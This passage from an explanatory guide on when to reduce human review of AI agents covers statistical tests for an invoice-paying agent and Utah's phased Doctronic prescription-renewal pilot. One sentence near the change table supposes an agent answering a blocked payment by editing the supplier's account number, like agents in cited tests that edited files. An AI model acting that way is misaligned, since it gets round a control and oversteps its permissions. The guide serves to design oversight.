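The 5% risk is the chance that a version with an error rate of 0.5% passes. The share of passing versions that have that error rate can be much higher. If nine in ten candidates had an error rate of 0.5% and the rest had 0.1%, about a third of those that passed would have the 0.5% rate.

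The calculation also depends on several assumptions:

- **Uniform sampling.** If the company picks half of its 200 audits by risk, only the other 100 count, and 734 clean audits take eight weeks.
- **Accurate auditors.** If auditors recognise only 60% of wrong payments, an agent with a true error rate of 0.5% appears to have a rate of 0.3%. The chance of wrongly ending approval then rises from 5% to about 36%. The company can correct for this by testing 0.06% against 0.3%, which takes 1,225 clean audits. It also has to investigate every flag, so that false alarms don't count as errors.
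- **An unchanged system.** The agent, its tools and the mix of invoices must stay the same throughout the test.

The company also must not keep rerunning a failed test on the same version until it passes. A bad agent with a 5% chance of passing each attempt has a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts.

The company should keep auditing after it stops requiring human approval, and require approval again if later evidence, such as a stock count, pushes the error rate above its limit.

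### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is relaxing human review in stages for an AI system that renews prescriptions. The system, from the company Doctronic, went live in January 2026 and covers about 190 drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It can't prescribe controlled substances, start a new treatment or change a dose. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases:

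1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every renewal afterwards.
3. After that, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month.

Review in phase two can still prevent harm. If a physician notices a mistake within a few days, a patient with a 90-day supply can stop taking the drug after a few doses. The invoice company has no such chance once the bank has settled a payment.

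Other accounts describe the phases differently. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a check of 10% of cases. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) applies the threshold of 250 to requests in each group of medicines, but the agreement counts patients and does not divide them by drug. The agreement lists at least nine classes of drugs, so 250 requests in each would come to at least 2,250, whereas 250 patients spread over 190 drugs average little more than one per drug.

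Even if none of the 250 patients received an unsafe renewal, the 95% upper limit on the rate of unsafe renewals would be 1.2%. The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no scores it must reach before the next phase.

On 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They argued that each refill requires a new clinical assessment, and that without one, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

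The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician still approved every renewal and that Doctronic would have to demonstrate "consistent safety" before phase two. They could also change or cancel the pilot at any time. This is a good answer for phase one, but the board's argument applies most strongly to the later phases, and the officials didn't define consistent safety.

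In May, Utah published results from the first five months of its AI prescribing pilot. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of these recommendations. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The AI referred the remaining 28% to a physician. Physicians considered 69% of these referrals appropriate and the rest overcautious.

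The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has since started an independent review. Doctronic has also cited an agreement rate of 97%, which counts a renewal as appropriate if either of two physicians approved it. According to Fierce Healthcare, a second physician looked at the cases where the first had wanted more information, so the second review could only raise the rate. If both physicians had to approve, the rate could not exceed 91%.

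The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, reports that physician reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other and that the disagreements generally involved mild risks. But the physicians based their judgements on information the AI had gathered. If it failed to ask about a new symptom, they could easily approve the same unsafe renewal. The American College of Physicians also warned that agreement rates alone do not show that the tool is safe to use independently.

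In later figures, covering January to September, the AI completed fewer than 600 of patients' 2,317 requests, or at most 26%. Nonalgorithmic takes these numbers from company data that KUER, a public radio station in Utah, published on 22 October. In the May results, the AI recommended 72% for renewal, but the two percentages probably have different denominators, because a request can fail before the AI makes a recommendation, for example if the system can't match the patient's name to the prescription.

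Two physicians both disagreed with the AI on 13 renewals that raised safety concerns. If the AI completed all 13, they made up more than 2% of the fewer than 600 renewals it completed. A physician's concern doesn't prove that a renewal would have caused harm, but a rate like this deserves investigation before anyone reduces human review.

The small number of completed renewals would also weaken the sampling in phase three. Fewer than 600 renewals in nine months is an average of at most 67 a month, so a 5–10% sample would contain about three to seven. If 1% of renewals were unsafe, physicians who checked seven a month would see an unsafe one about every 14 months. Setting a minimum number of reviews would give better protection than a percentage alone.

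Utah's newer pilots set different conditions for reducing human review. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), physicians check Nolla Health's acne prescriptions before they go out for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians check the prescriptions weekly, after they go out. They then check at least 10% each month. A physician chosen by the licensing board oversees the reviews. August AI, which renews prescriptions, and Expect Fitness, which offers pelvic floor therapy, need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight, regardless of how many patients they reach.

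### What restarts the count

Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since physicians had found some referrals overcautious. This might help patients, but the 91% agreement rate was measured on the more cautious system. The additional approvals would be more doubtful cases, which the current system refers, so physicians might agree with them less often.

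Under its agreement with Utah, Doctronic is expected to update the system regularly, but an update does not restart the patient count. According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, warns that vendors may significantly change a tool after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny as before.

For the invoice company, how much evidence remains valid depends on the change:

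| Change | Evidence that remains valid | Evidence the company needs again |
|---|---|---|
| A new model | Property tests of a gate whose code hasn't changed | Replay, then the sequential test from zero |
| A new tool that edits supplier records | Results for the bank simulator | Property tests and simulated tasks that include the tool, then the sequential test from zero |
| Permission to pay up to $50,000 instead of $5,000 | Audits of payments up to $5,000 | Property tests of the new limit, and a separate count for larger payments |
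| Suppliers in another country | Audits of existing suppliers | New replay cases, and a separate count for these suppliers |

A new tool can also change how an agent handles old tasks. For example, an agent that can edit supplier records might respond to a blocked payment by changing the account number on file, much like the agents that edited files in Ji and colleagues' tests.

When an agent gets a larger payment limit or a new group of suppliers, the company should count errors on the new payments separately, because the old payments could hide a problem. Suppose the agent makes errors in 0.1% of its 8,000 usual payments and 3% of 100 payments to foreign suppliers. The overall error rate is only 0.14%. Staff should keep approving the foreign payments until the agent has passed a separate test on them, even if it handles all the others alone. The company can audit every foreign payment,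 since there are only 100 a week.

The test takes six weeks on average for a good agent. If it restarts from zero after every change, a company that changes the model's instructions every fortnight would rarely complete it. The company can group changes into fewer releases or shorten the test by auditing more payments each week.

For a very small change, it may also be able to keep some of the earlier evidence. If both versions run on the same random invoices, then

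new error rate ≤ old error rate + share of invoices that the new version pays differently,

where "differently" includes paying an invoice that the old version refused. Suppose the company replays 3,000 recent invoices and finds no such differences. The 95% upper limit on the share is 0.1%, so the new version's error rate is probably at most 0.1 percentage points higher than the old one's. This is still too much if the old rate was already at the limit. The comparison also covers only the kinds of invoice in the sample, and only decisions that the replay reproduces correctly.

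Some changes come from outside the company. The provider of a hosted model may alter it without changing its name, or fraudsters may start sending a new kind of invoice. Each week, the company can rerun a fixed set of invoices several times to look for changes in the model. To look for changes in the invoices, it can compare the week's mix of suppliers, amounts and escalations with the mix during the test. Neither check would reveal well-disguised fraud, which is another reason to continue the random audits.

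### From an audit finding to a planted error

Suppose an auditor finds one of the false inspections, on a $900 invoice. The company stops paying the supplier and searches its earlier invoices, but only the audited payment counts as an error in the sequential test.

The company then adds the false invoice to its incident file, along with a genuine inspection invoice that has almost the same details. Nothing on file distinguishes the two, so the company also starts requiring someone at the factory to confirm each inspection. In the replay, only the genuine invoice has a confirmation, so the agent should pay it and send the false one to staff.

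The new process also makes it possible to state a rule. For every service invoice *i*,

*g*(*i*) = allow only if an employee at the site has confirmed job *i*, and no other payment has used that confirmation.

The property test generates invoices with missing confirmations, confirmations of other jobs and confirmations already used for an earlier payment. The company also makes a mutant version of the gate, altered so that it checks whether a confirmation exists but ignores which job it refers to. If the tests don't detect this mutant, they need another case.

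Once the rule is live, the morning script sends the gate an inspection invoice that has no confirmation but is otherwise acceptable. For the auditors, the company plants a variant that the new rule would allow: a bill from an invented cleaning firm, with a confirmation from an employee who was on holiday on the day of the visit. The variant tests whether auditors check who gave the confirmation and how that person could have known about the work. An exact copy of the inspection fraud might show only that they remember the original case.

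The company shouldn't remove the original error from the sequential test just because the new rule would now block it. The audits without errors also came from the old system, so removing only the error would make the new system look better than the evidence supports. Instead, the company should restart the count with the new rule in place.

Some findings never become rules. If the inspector came but spent ten minutes on a job that should have taken a day, the confirmation would be genuine, but the company would still have paid too much. A fixed minimum time would block some honest invoices, and dishonest suppliers would learn how much time to claim. The company can add the case to its replay corpus and plant similar ones for auditors to find, but a person still has to decide what the work was worth.
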